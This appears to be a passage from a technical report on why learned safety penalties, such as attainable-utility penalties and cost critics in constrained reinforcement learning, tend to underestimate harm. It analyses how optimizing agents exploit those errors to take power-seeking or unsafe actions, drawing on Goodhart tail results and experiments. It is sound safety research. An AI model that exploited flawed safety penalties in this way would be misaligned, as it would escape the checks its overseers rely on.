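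The same difficulty arises in published classifications. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the Goodhart variants to coding agents, with looser definitions. A single worthless test could fit both its extremal example, tests that execute lines of code without checking their logic, and its causal example, tests that pass without the development work that normally makes tests a sign of correct code.

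Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures by whether someone was wrong about which variables affect which, how they do so, or how much is random. On this view, every Goodhart problem comes from such a mistake, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the causal variant requires no misunderstanding. With a learned penalty, the designer can know things that the estimator doesn't reflect. For example, the designer may know that covering a lens doesn't reduce power, but that doesn't help if the estimator's only input is the image.

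### When selecting on a proxy stops helping

The harm from heavy selection depends partly on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They first assume ξ is independent of G and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M. The answer depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ. Extreme values quickly become very rare in a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but remain much more common in a power law, which has a heavy tail.

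| Goal G | Discrepancy ξ | Effect of selecting harder for M |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The expected goal keeps rising, though M and G become less correlated among the top options |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The expected goal rises, then levels off below its maximum |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | The expected goal rises, then falls back to what a random choice gives |
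| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | M becomes an excellent guide to G |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | M and G become negatively correlated among the top options |

In the exponential case, once the threshold for M is above 1, raising it further doesn't change the mix of goals among the options that pass. This is because an exponential error that exceeds some size has the same chance of exceeding it by a given amount, whatever that size is. If errors average 0.1, the expected goal stays at 0.90.

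If the errors follow a power law, a difference of at most 1 in the goal matters less as the threshold rises, because nearly all of a very high M is error. Suppose errors start at 0.1 and their density falls off as ξ^−3.5. The expected value of the goal is then 0.88 among options with M above 1.1, 0.64 among those with M above 2 and 0.52 among those with M above 10, compared with 0.5 for an option chosen at random.

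El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from the case of a bounded goal with power-law errors. Even if M and G have an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The warning doesn't apply in every case, since in their example with two power laws, selection became harmful only when it reached about one option in four million.

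They also simulated a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how strongly past recommendations would shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal correlated at 0.8. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any version was 56,539.

Selecting for M can do much more harm when the errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is worse. Selecting for M then drives the expected goal toward minus infinity.

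Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze two more dependent cases. If G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among options with M above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, this keeps rising with m regardless of the covariance. They call this outcome benign. In the other case, large errors go with low values of the goal, and selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. A thinner tail then makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of the pattern under independence. This is a single constructed example, so it shows that dependence can matter but not how often it does.

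The two papers define "strong" and "weak" effects differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong when M and G are negatively correlated among the top options, and weak when the correlation is near zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only if the goal falls to its minimum, and weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. When the goal is uniformly distributed and the errors follow a power law, the effect is strong under the first definition and weak under the second.

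Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the discrepancy can grow along the many dimensions that a training objective leaves unconstrained, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result about misspecified rewards. It concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless specifying that reward takes an astronomical number of bits. A suitably constrained agent can still improve on the present state.

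### The floor under an estimated penalty

Applying the tail results to a power penalty means setting G to −P and M to −P̂, so ξ is the underestimation, P − P̂. The theorems assume that an agent can select for ever higher values of M. This assumption fails for AUP because its penalty is a sum of absolute values. P̂ therefore cannot fall below zero, so M cannot exceed zero and the underestimation cannot exceed P.

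The floor at zero also means that, in general, the error can't be independent of the exact penalty. An action with an exact penalty of 0.2 can be underestimated by at most 0.2, while one with an exact penalty of 200 can be underestimated by up to 200. The possible underestimation is greatest where the goal is worst, which resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case. A low P̂ can even indicate high power. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula, the expected goal falls with m if c is below −a. For a penalty, this happens when underestimation grows by more than one unit for each extra unit of P, so P̂ falls as power rises. Their condition that the goal varies more than the discrepancy excludes this case, but a designer has no guarantee that a learned penalty meets that condition.

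The harm has a limit. Turner and colleagues drew auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, so at their default discount factor of 0.996 every true auxiliary Q-value lies between 0 and 250. Before scaling, P is therefore at most 250 per auxiliary reward, or 7,500 for their default of 30, and P̂ can underestimate it by no more than that. This is large compared with the reward of 1 that their agents earned for completing a task. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, and 99% of the plans with a P̂ of zero also have a P of zero, while the other 1% have a P of 250. The average P of all these plans is then 2.5.

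Scaling the penalty doesn't remove the problem. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, and doing nothing leads to shutdown after one more step, then SCALE is 1. An action that avoids shutdown for good then has a scaled penalty of 249, so an estimate of zero would be too low by 249.

The floor at zero comes from AUP's formula, and other learned penalties may lack it. If a network predicts the penalty directly, or if the estimate of SCALE is negative, P̂ can fall below zero and become a reward. The designer can raise negative estimates to zero, but this doesn't make the agent safe. In the 20-action example, a risky action with an estimated penalty of zero still scores higher than doing nothing, because it earns task reward.

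A designer could also penalize the signed change in attainable utility, so that losing power counts as negative. This avoids the upward bias that absolute values give to harmless actions, but it lets the penalty fall below zero. For each auxiliary reward, the true change lies between −250 and 250, so even if the designer keeps estimates within that range, an estimate can be as much as 500 too low. A harmless action could then appear to give up power and receive a bonus, which would grow with λ. If the designer doesn't limit the estimates, errors can also be independent of the true change, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results apply more directly. With power-law errors, selecting more and more strongly for low estimates would eventually reduce power no more than choosing at random.

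## Auxiliary value estimates in states only the penalized policy reaches

A learned Q-function tends to have its largest errors on states and actions missing from its training data, and a penalized agent is likely to encounter some of these. The Q-function learns from data collected by a reference policy, such as one that explores at random or pursues the auxiliary rewards. The penalized policy pursues the task instead, so it can encounter states and actions that are rare or absent in that data.

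In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name "extrapolation error" to errors in learned values for states or actions that are missing or rare in the training data.

### How it differs from noise

More data from the same reference policy reduces noise that varies between training samples. But if that policy never takes an action in some state, even unlimited data from it will contain no example of that action in that state. The action's learned value then depends on the estimator's starting values and on how it generalizes from other actions. Fujimoto and colleagues note that even an action that appears in the data can have a poor estimate if it is rare, because training mostly reduces the error on common actions.

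As in the dosage example, several estimators can agree and still be wrong. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong about inputs far from their training data.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much the source of the data matters by training two agents side by side on a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same million steps of experience, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent learned from an expert's data and soon began taking actions unlike the expert's because its Q-function overrated them.

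An agent that gathers new data can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, but an agent trained on fixed data cannot. A fixed penalty estimator's errors also persist unless the designer retrains it on the states the penalized policy reaches.

These agents sought high Q-values, so they favored actions whose values were overestimated. A policy that minimizes a cost critic, a learned Q-function for future safety costs, instead favors actions whose costs are underestimated. AUP is more complicated because its penalty is the difference between two Q-values, and an error in either one can raise or lower the penalty.

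### An action missing from the data

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and there is one auxiliary reward. An action called "grab" is available only now. It takes the agent to a room where it stays forever and collects an auxiliary reward of 1 per step. If the agent does nothing, it will never collect any.

Being in the room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Grab is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the room is one step away. The no-op is worth 0, so the exact penalty P is 9. (This leaves out the division by SCALE, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife.) An estimator that never saw grab gives it the same value as the no-op, so the estimated penalty P̂ is 0. If grab earns a task reward of 1 and the penalty weight λ is 0.5, the scores are:

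| | Penalty for grab | Score for grab |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9 | 1 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.5 |
| Estimated | 0 | 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1 |

Doing nothing earns no task reward and scores 0, so the agent grabs.

This can easily happen when Q-learning stores its values in a table. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a result implying that an action missing from a fixed dataset keeps its initial value. If every entry in the table starts at zero, grab and the no-op both end up at zero.

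Starting the table at 10 would give grab an estimated penalty of 10, and the agent would not take it. But high initial values hide losses of power. If doing nothing were worth 9 and an untried action reduced that to 0, an initial value of 10 would give the action a penalty of 1 instead of 9.

In general, let d be the true difference between the action's Q-value and the no-op's, and let e be the error in the estimate of d. The estimated penalty |d + e| is too low exactly when e has the opposite sign to d and |e| < 2|d|. Q-values in the example lie between 0 and 10, so if the no-op's estimate is right, any estimate for grab below 9 makes the penalty too low. Extrapolation error can go in either direction, but most possible errors for an action like grab lower the penalty.

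The error can also spread to actions that the estimator has seen many times. Suppose one step earlier, the agent can walk to the place where grab is available, and waiting instead leads nowhere. Walking is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. But Q-learning computes the value of walking from the highest estimated value in the next state, which is 0, so walking also gets a value of 0, however often it appears in the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the highest value belongs to an unfamiliar action that the Q-function overrates, and the update passes the overestimate backward.

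The estimate for walking matches its training target exactly, so a designer watching the training loss will see nothing wrong. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) give the general rule that, along a fixed path with a known value at the end, the error in a state's value equals the sum of the one-step errors from that state on. A one-step error is the gap between an estimate and the target computed from the next estimate. With discounting, later errors count for less. If the estimator gives the room a value of 0, each estimate there differs from its target by only 1, but the discounted errors add up to 10. None of these errors appears in the training loss, because the data contain no visits to the room.

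Random one-step errors also build up. Xu and colleagues calculate that the total error grows with the square root of the path length if the one-step errors are nearly independent. Without discounting, one-step errors of 0.1 would typically add up to about 3 over 1,000 steps, or to 100 if they all had the same sign.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this build-up in a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared standard Q-learning, which computes its training targets from one step ahead, with a version that computes them from 64 steps ahead. The two had similar training errors, but the standard version's Q-values were much less accurate, and their errors grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and lower learning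 rates helped little or not at all. The data covered every state and action, so these errors did not come from extrapolation, but the result shows that a small training error is poor evidence of accurate Q-values even with complete data.

Researchers are still trying to fix the problem. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) adds a term to the training loss that penalizes Q-values when they violate known inequalities. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) attributes the problem to unfamiliar actions in the targets and shifts the targets toward actions on which two Q-networks disagree less.

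In an AUP penalty, the later errors cancel if an action and the no-op soon lead to the same states. But the grab action leads to states that the no-op never reaches, so its later errors remain. Errors therefore build up most for irreversible actions, which AUP is most meant to discourage.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, lists the need to compute optimal auxiliary Q-functions as one of AUP's three key limitations. It allows arbitrary scoring functions instead, but a learned scoring function can also have extrapolation error.

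### What neural networks predict on unfamiliar inputs

A neural network doesn't store a separate value for each action in each state, so its estimate for an unseen action depends on how it generalizes. The evidence is mixed on whether it would give grab and the no-op similar estimates.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a neural network's predictions often drift toward a constant close to the best single guess possible without seeing the input. They observed this on eight image and text datasets, with three loss functions and two types of network. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's fixed bias terms largely determine the output.

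A Q-network that takes the action as an input and returns a single number has only one constant to drift toward. In a very unfamiliar state, the action and the no-op would then have similar values, and P̂ would be close to zero. But many Q-networks have a separate output for each action, and each output drifts toward its own average.

In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes and for abstaining. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0, so the average reward was −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions approached these averages, so the difference between the predicted rewards for classifying and abstaining approached 3.5 instead of zero.

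With this kind of network, the AUP penalty in an unfamiliar state would drift toward the gap between the action's average Q-value in training and the no-op's. If opening a gate raised attainable utility by 2 on average, the estimated penalty would be about 2, even for an unfamiliar gate that raised it by 200. Gains and losses would also cancel, because the network averages them before AUP takes the absolute value. If opening gates raised or lowered attainable utility by 5 equally often, the average exact penalty would be 5, but the estimate would drift toward zero. The drift can also inflate penalties. If the reference policy did nothing mainly in low-value states, the no-op's average would be low, and harmless actions in unfamiliar states would look like gains in power.

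Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered images to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant. This matters for penalties because a penalized agent also selects inputs for their effect on a network's output. They did not test Q-learning but suggest it for further research.

Other networks continue the trend they learned at the edge of their data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) identifies this as a major cause of overestimated Q-values. In four robot-control and navigation datasets, the average size of the actions was 62% to 84% of the maximum, but the actions that a learned Q-function rated highest averaged 95% to 99%. If the no-op is a small and familiar action, estimates that rise with action size in this way would inflate the penalty for large, harmless actions.

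Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, limits such trends. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that an infinitely wide network without it can produce unbounded outputs far from some training sets, and that a single normalization layer keeps the outputs bounded. Bounded outputs can still be badly wrong. In their experiments on a straight line and a parabola, the outputs of networks with normalization leveled off soon outside the range of the data, while the true functions kept changing.

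Borrowing methods from research on fixed datasets could make the penalty worse. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions* combines layer normalization with larger rewards to keep Q-values low for unfamiliar actions, because an agent seeking high Q-values should avoid actions it knows nothing about. But in an AUP penalty, lowering the Q-value of grab toward that of the no-op makes grab look safer.

Even an estimate that rises without limit can rise too slowly to match the true value. Rocha and colleagues trained a small network on the function x² between −3 and 3. At x = 200, it predicted about 1,100, but the correct value is 40,000. If power grew like x² outside the training data and a learned estimate made the same error, the estimated penalty would keep rising but would be 97% below the exact penalty at that point.

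Rocha and colleagues argue that both patterns occur, but in different settings. Networks tend to diverge if they have few inputs, no normalization and an unbounded output, and tend toward a constant if they have many inputs, normalization or a bounded output. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible, moderate value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. An AUP penalty makes this problem worse, since designers expect an estimate near zero for a safe action.

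### The SafeLife experiment

Turner and colleagues' SafeLife study is the main real example of training a policy against a learned AUP penalty in a large environment. The agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells and can create or destroy cells next to it. Its task reward ignores green cells, so it can damage green patterns without losing reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have been without the agent.

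Training had three stages:

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used the resulting images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. This one compressed each image to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward.
2. An agent pursued the auxiliary reward for a million steps, and the auxiliary Q-network learned from its experience.
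3. The researchers froze the Q-network and trained a new agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty. They raised λ gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The second stage used a modified form of proximal policy optimization instead of Q-learning. The Q-network therefore estimated what the auxiliary agent would earn by following its own policy, which may be less than the optimum. Suppose the agent in the grab example could leave the room, and the auxiliary agent had a 50% chance of leaving permanently at each step. Grab would then be worth 1.6 under the auxiliary agent's policy, although the attainable utility is 9. Such an estimate can be too low even for actions that are common in the data.

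The auxiliary agent received no reward for doing the task, so it had little incentive to visit the states that a successful task agent creates. But both agents trained on the same eight levels, and the researchers also tested the final agent on those levels, which limited how unfamiliar the states could be.

The table compares the penalized agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

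| SafeLife task | What earns reward | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Creating gray cells in marked areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Removing red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| append-still | Creating gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Creating gray cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

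The training schedule had two exceptions. On append-still, all agents trained for an extra million steps. For append-spawn, they trained first on append-still-easy for two million steps, and the auxiliary Q-network learned from both tasks.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In separate runs on append-still-easy with the same default settings, the penalized agent caused just over half of the unpenalized agent's side effects, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. Turner and colleagues' data suggest that the results depend on which levels the random generator produces.

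The frozen penalty still reduced side effects on every task after 3.9 million steps of optimization. But Turner and colleagues did not measure the Q-network's error along the final agent's path, so the study demonstrates the conditions for exploitation without establishing that it happened, or how much of the remaining damage came from underestimated penalties. Some of the damage may have come from a λ that was too low, or from an auxiliary reward that barely depended on the green cells, which would make even the exact penalty too low. The choice of auxiliary reward clearly mattered. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with a random projection of the image, the penalty made no difference to side effects on prune-still-easy, though it removed 48% of them on append-spawn.

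The separate runs on append-still-easy give some indirect evidence that the quality of the estimate matters. The researchers tried autoencoders that compressed each image to 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers, and made auxiliary rewards from random combinations of those numbers. In most settings, more numbers meant more side effects. Agents also had more trouble learning to pursue rewards made from more numbers, which presumably made the auxiliary Q-function less accurate. This fits the idea that poor estimates weaken the penalty, but the cause could just as well be noise as extrapolation error.

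The penalty also performed worse with more auxiliary rewards, and poorly with more than two. This surprised Turner and colleagues, because extra auxiliary rewards had reduced side effects in their earlier gridworlds, one of which needed about five. Averaging over more rewards should also cancel some of the errors in the individual Q-functions. Turner and colleagues could not explain the poor results and hoped that better tools for interpreting the Q-networks would help. They did suggest that one reward could be enough to detect most of the damage, because destroying patterns probably lowers attainable utility for many reward functions at once.

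They also varied λ. At a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely.

Varying the number of levels came closest to testing the estimates in unfamiliar states. In the most demanding setting, every episode took place in a new level, so the frozen Q-network was always estimating values in levels where it had not trained. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than using no penalty, however many levels there were. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so they were probably much more familiar to the network than the room behind grab.

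## Measured underestimation in critics that a policy minimizes

Turner and colleagues did not compare the estimated penalty with the exact one along their SafeLife agent's path. Other researchers have made this kind of comparison for cost critics, the learned Q-functions that predict an agent's future safety costs. A policy trained to keep a cost critic's predictions low resembles a penalized policy, but its true costs are much easier to measure than power because researchers can run the policy many times and add up the costs.

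### Cost critics and the Lagrange multiplier

Cost critics come from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget d. A robot might incur a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard, with a budget of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, such an agent usually learns two critics, one for reward and one for cost. The policy then maximizes

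Q_r(s, a) − λ · (Q_c(s, a) − d)

Here Q_r is the reward critic, Q_c is the cost critic and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. λ plays the same role as AUP's penalty weight, but during training the algorithm raises it when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under budget. Because critics usually predict discounted costs, the budget must be discounted as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps becomes about 2.5.

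Some algorithms use the critic's cost estimate to adjust λ. An underestimate then both makes costly actions look acceptable and lowers λ. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be accurate enough to show whether the cost exceeds a fixed budget. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 26 and the estimate is 24, λ falls when it should rise.

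Other algorithms adjust λ using the costs the agent actually incurs, so repeated violations raise λ even if the critic fails to predict them. AUP has no such correction because its designer sets λ, and nobody can correct it by observing how much power the agent has gained.

### How minimization biases the critic

By the optimizer's curse, the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to be underestimated even if the critic's errors average zero. Most constrained agents don't pick that action directly. They have a separate policy network, and training shifts it toward actions with lower estimated costs. For these agents, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, adapt an argument from research on overestimated rewards. Take one policy and update it slightly in two ways, once to lower the true cost Q_c,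 which gives the policy π, and once to lower the learned estimate Q̂_c, which gives π̂. If the updates are small enough, then on average

Q̂_c(π̂) ≤ Q̂_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π) ≤ Q_c(π̂)

The first inequality holds because the update to π̂ lowers the learned estimate as fast as possible, and the last holds because the update to π does the same for the true cost. The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of π. Together they imply that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy the agent adopts. The argument doesn't cover a critic whose estimates start out too high.

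The bias can then grow, because the critic learns from its own estimates. Its target for an action is the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the next action, which the policy chose partly because its estimated cost was low. For example, suppose the policy chooses between two equally costly actions in every state, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lower estimate is then 0.056 below the true cost on average. If every round of training passes this bias back to earlier states and adds new noise of the same size, the total bias approaches 0.056/(1 − γ), which is about 0.6 when γ is 0.9 and 5.6 when γ is 0.99. With γ at 0.99, a policy with a true discounted cost of 8 would appear to cost 2.4, which is within a budget of 2.5.

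Overestimates don't build up in the same way. Gao and colleagues note that the policy avoids actions with high estimates, which limits how far those estimates spread into other targets.

In extreme cases, estimates can fall outside the possible range. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026), in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, trained a standard constrained agent as a baseline. Costs were 0 or 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the true discounted total cost had to lie between 0 and 100. The critic's estimate fell to about −800, and the agent's reward collapsed. The researchers attribute this to a policy that could keep lowering the estimated cost without limit, and they fixed it by preventing estimates from falling below zero. This floor stops the divergence, but an estimate of zero can still be too low by up to 100.

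### Estimated costs compared with measured costs

Gao and colleagues looked for underestimation in two established algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. Both algorithms' critics consistently underestimated the cost in several environments. Gao and colleagues call the gap significant but show its size only in graphs.

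Their remedy is a memory of unsafe states the agent visited recently. During the critic's training, the algorithm adds an extra cost to any state that resembles one in memory, and adjusts its size by comparing earlier estimates with measured costs. They tested it on eight tasks with a cost budget of 25. In four, a simulated robot had to reach goals among hazards or circle an area without crossing its boundaries. In the other four, a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. The gap between estimated and measured costs shrank toward zero. Violations fell substantially on the navigation tasks, and on the running tasks the agent stayed within budget throughout training.

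This doesn't prove that underestimation caused the original violations. An extra cost near known hazards would keep an agent away from them even if its critic had been accurate. When Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with a constant, a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising the estimates does not reliably reduce violations. They also trained two critics and used the higher estimate. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation without eliminating it, and the agent kept to its budget less well than with the memory-based cost. We would expect this result if underestimation caused the violations, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

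It is also unclear how much of the gap came from minimization. Both algorithms train their critics on new episodes from the current policy, and in Gao and colleagues' implementation the critics predict the cost from a state without comparing actions. Minimization can therefore affect the critics only through changes in the policy. A critic that lags behind an increasingly risky policy would also underestimate the cost.

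Wu and colleagues studied SAC-Lag, an algorithm in which minimization has a more direct effect. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with soft actor-critic, which reuses experience from earlier versions of the policy. Its cost critic estimates the cost of individual actions, and the policy moves toward those with low estimates. Reusing old experience also makes the estimates noisier, because the current policy may choose actions that earlier versions rarely took. On two tasks, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes to approximate its true cost. The critic severely underestimated this cost, and the agent often exceeded its budget. They show the size of the gap only in a graph, as they do for the other algorithms.

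The solution uses four to six cost critics that differ only in their starting weights. The policy minimizes the average of their estimates plus k times the standard deviation, so it avoids actions on which the critics disagree. An additional term keeps the policy and λ from oscillating. Setting k to zero removes the safety margin and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged, which makes it a more controlled test than comparing two algorithms. With k at zero, violations rose considerably, and on two of the harder navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within budget.

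A safety margin would reduce violations even if the critics were unbiased, because the agent would aim for a cost below its budget. But on Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, and PointButton2, a navigation task, the critics' estimates grew closer together during training, so the margin shrank. The estimates also approached the measured costs, and the agent's costs settled near the budget. If the margin had worked only by making the agent overcautious, costs should have climbed back above the budget as the margin shrank. This is evidence that inaccurate estimates caused at least some of the violations.

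### Rare costs as another explanation

On PointButton2, the critic did not overestimate costs early in training, even with the safety margin. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task and therefore hard to learn. If a critic's estimates start near zero and its training data contain few costs, it will underestimate costs even if no policy is minimizing them.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found more evidence for this explanation. They compared estimated costs with recorded costs on five navigation tasks where the agent incurred costs only occasionally. Early in training, critics underestimated costs and agents exceeded their cost budgets. Changing how the agent explored made little difference on the navigation tasks where they tried it, so they concluded that underestimation was the main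 obstacle when costs are rare. With their own method, the bias shrank toward zero as training continued, while the other algorithms were unstable or overestimated costs.

Timing helps separate the two explanations. Rare costs should cause the most underestimation early in training, before the critic has seen many of them, whereas minimization continues as long as the policy is training. Gao and colleagues found consistent underestimation during training, which fits minimization better, although slow learning could also contribute. A cleaner test would train the same critic for a fixed policy that ignores it, because any underestimation that remained could not come from minimization.

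Large gains in power may also be rare in an AUP agent's training data, so an auxiliary Q-function could miss them even before a policy starts exploiting its errors.

### Fixed datasets

In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that minimizing cost estimates and learning from one's own estimates also lead to underestimation when an agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Their method raises the cost estimates, adds a safety margin like Wu and colleagues' and keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset. They represent that behaviour with a diffusion model, a type of generative network.

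They did not compare estimated costs with true ones. Instead, they report the cost of the finished policies, scaled so that anything above 1 is over budget:

| Running robot | Imitating the dataset | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | Guo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 14.7 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 5.38 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.30 |

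BCQ-Lag penalizes costs with a Lagrange multiplier, and CPQ deliberately overestimates them. On three of the four tasks, BCQ-Lag went further over budget than plain imitation, which has no cost critic to exploit. This is consistent with a policy exploiting underestimated costs, but BCQ-Lag also optimizes for reward, and its multiplier may have been too low. Plain imitation also went over budget, which shows that the dataset contained plenty of costly behaviour.

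CPQ stayed within budget on three tasks, though its reward on Ant was −1.01, on a scale where the worst episode in the dataset scores 0. Guo and colleagues' own method met the budget on all four tasks, with rewards between 0.68 and 0.88. Their method combines several safeguards, so these results can't show how much the higher cost estimates contributed. The results are evidence that caution helps with fixed data, but the study doesn't measure underestimation.

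### Which AUP designs resemble cost critics

A cost critic's bias can build up only if the critic keeps learning and its targets include estimates for actions that the policy chose because their estimated costs were low. Learned quantities in AUP differ on both points.

| Learned quantity | Keeps learning as the policy changes? | Do its targets depend on the policy's choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | Yes | Yes |
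| Frozen auxiliary Q-function, as in SafeLife | No | No |
| Auxiliary Q-function that learns alongside the agent, as in *Conservative Agency* | Yes | No, they use the best action for the auxiliary reward |
| Value function for the penalized reward | Yes | Yes |
| Critic that predicts future penalties, with a budget for them | Yes | Yes |

SafeLife's Q-network is frozen during the final stage of training, so it can't develop this bias then. The policy may still find errors the network already has, but it can't make them larger.

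An auxiliary Q-function that keeps learning doesn't develop this underestimation either, because its targets use the action with the highest auxiliary value, regardless of what the agent does to lower its penalty.

AUP's PENALTY also differs from cost critics in that errors shared by an action and the no-op cancel. In the example with two equally costly actions, nearly all of the 5.6 underestimate is common to both, so it would have little effect on PENALTY. It matters for a cost critic because the algorithm compares the estimate with a fixed budget. The large gaps measured in cost critics therefore do not show how far off an AUP penalty would be. That depends on how much the error differs between an action and the no-op, which neither Gao and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured.

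The agent's value function for the penalized reward is a closer match. Its targets contain R − λP̂, so underestimates of the penalty add up over time. If the penalty is too low by 0.1 at every step, with a λ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.99, the value function is too high by 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. If the agent uses Q-learning, maximizing over noisy value estimates adds further upward bias. SafeLife's agent did not use Q-learning, but Gao and colleagues found biased critics in on-policy algorithms like SafeLife's.

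Running the agent would not reveal the error of 5. The value function may perfectly predict the rewards the agent receives, because those rewards already contain the estimated penalty. A designer can measure underestimation in a cost critic because the environment supplies the true costs, but to do the same for AUP, the designer would need the exact penalties at each step.

The resemblance would be strongest if the agent had a budget for its total future penalties and a critic were trained to predict them, because that critic would be a cost critic with P̂ as the cost. It could underestimate the sum of the estimated penalties, and each of those penalties could itself be too low.

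Simsir and colleagues' own method is structured much like AUP. At each step, it subtracts from the reward a learned value between 0 and 1, multiplied by λ. The learned value is higher when a safety cost is more likely or will come sooner. The method keeps updating this value from the agent's experience, and its range rules out estimates like −800, but it can still be close to zero in a dangerous state. The method also adjusts λ using the costs the agent actually incurs, so if the learned value is too low and violations continue, the penalty gets heavier. This helps only if the learned value is above zero, because multiplying zero by a larger λ still gives no penalty.

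## When the best-paying actions are the worst-estimated ones

An underestimated penalty matters only if the agent takes the action, and the agent is most likely to take actions with high task reward. A small average error is therefore most dangerous when the estimator most underestimates the power of the actions with the highest task reward.

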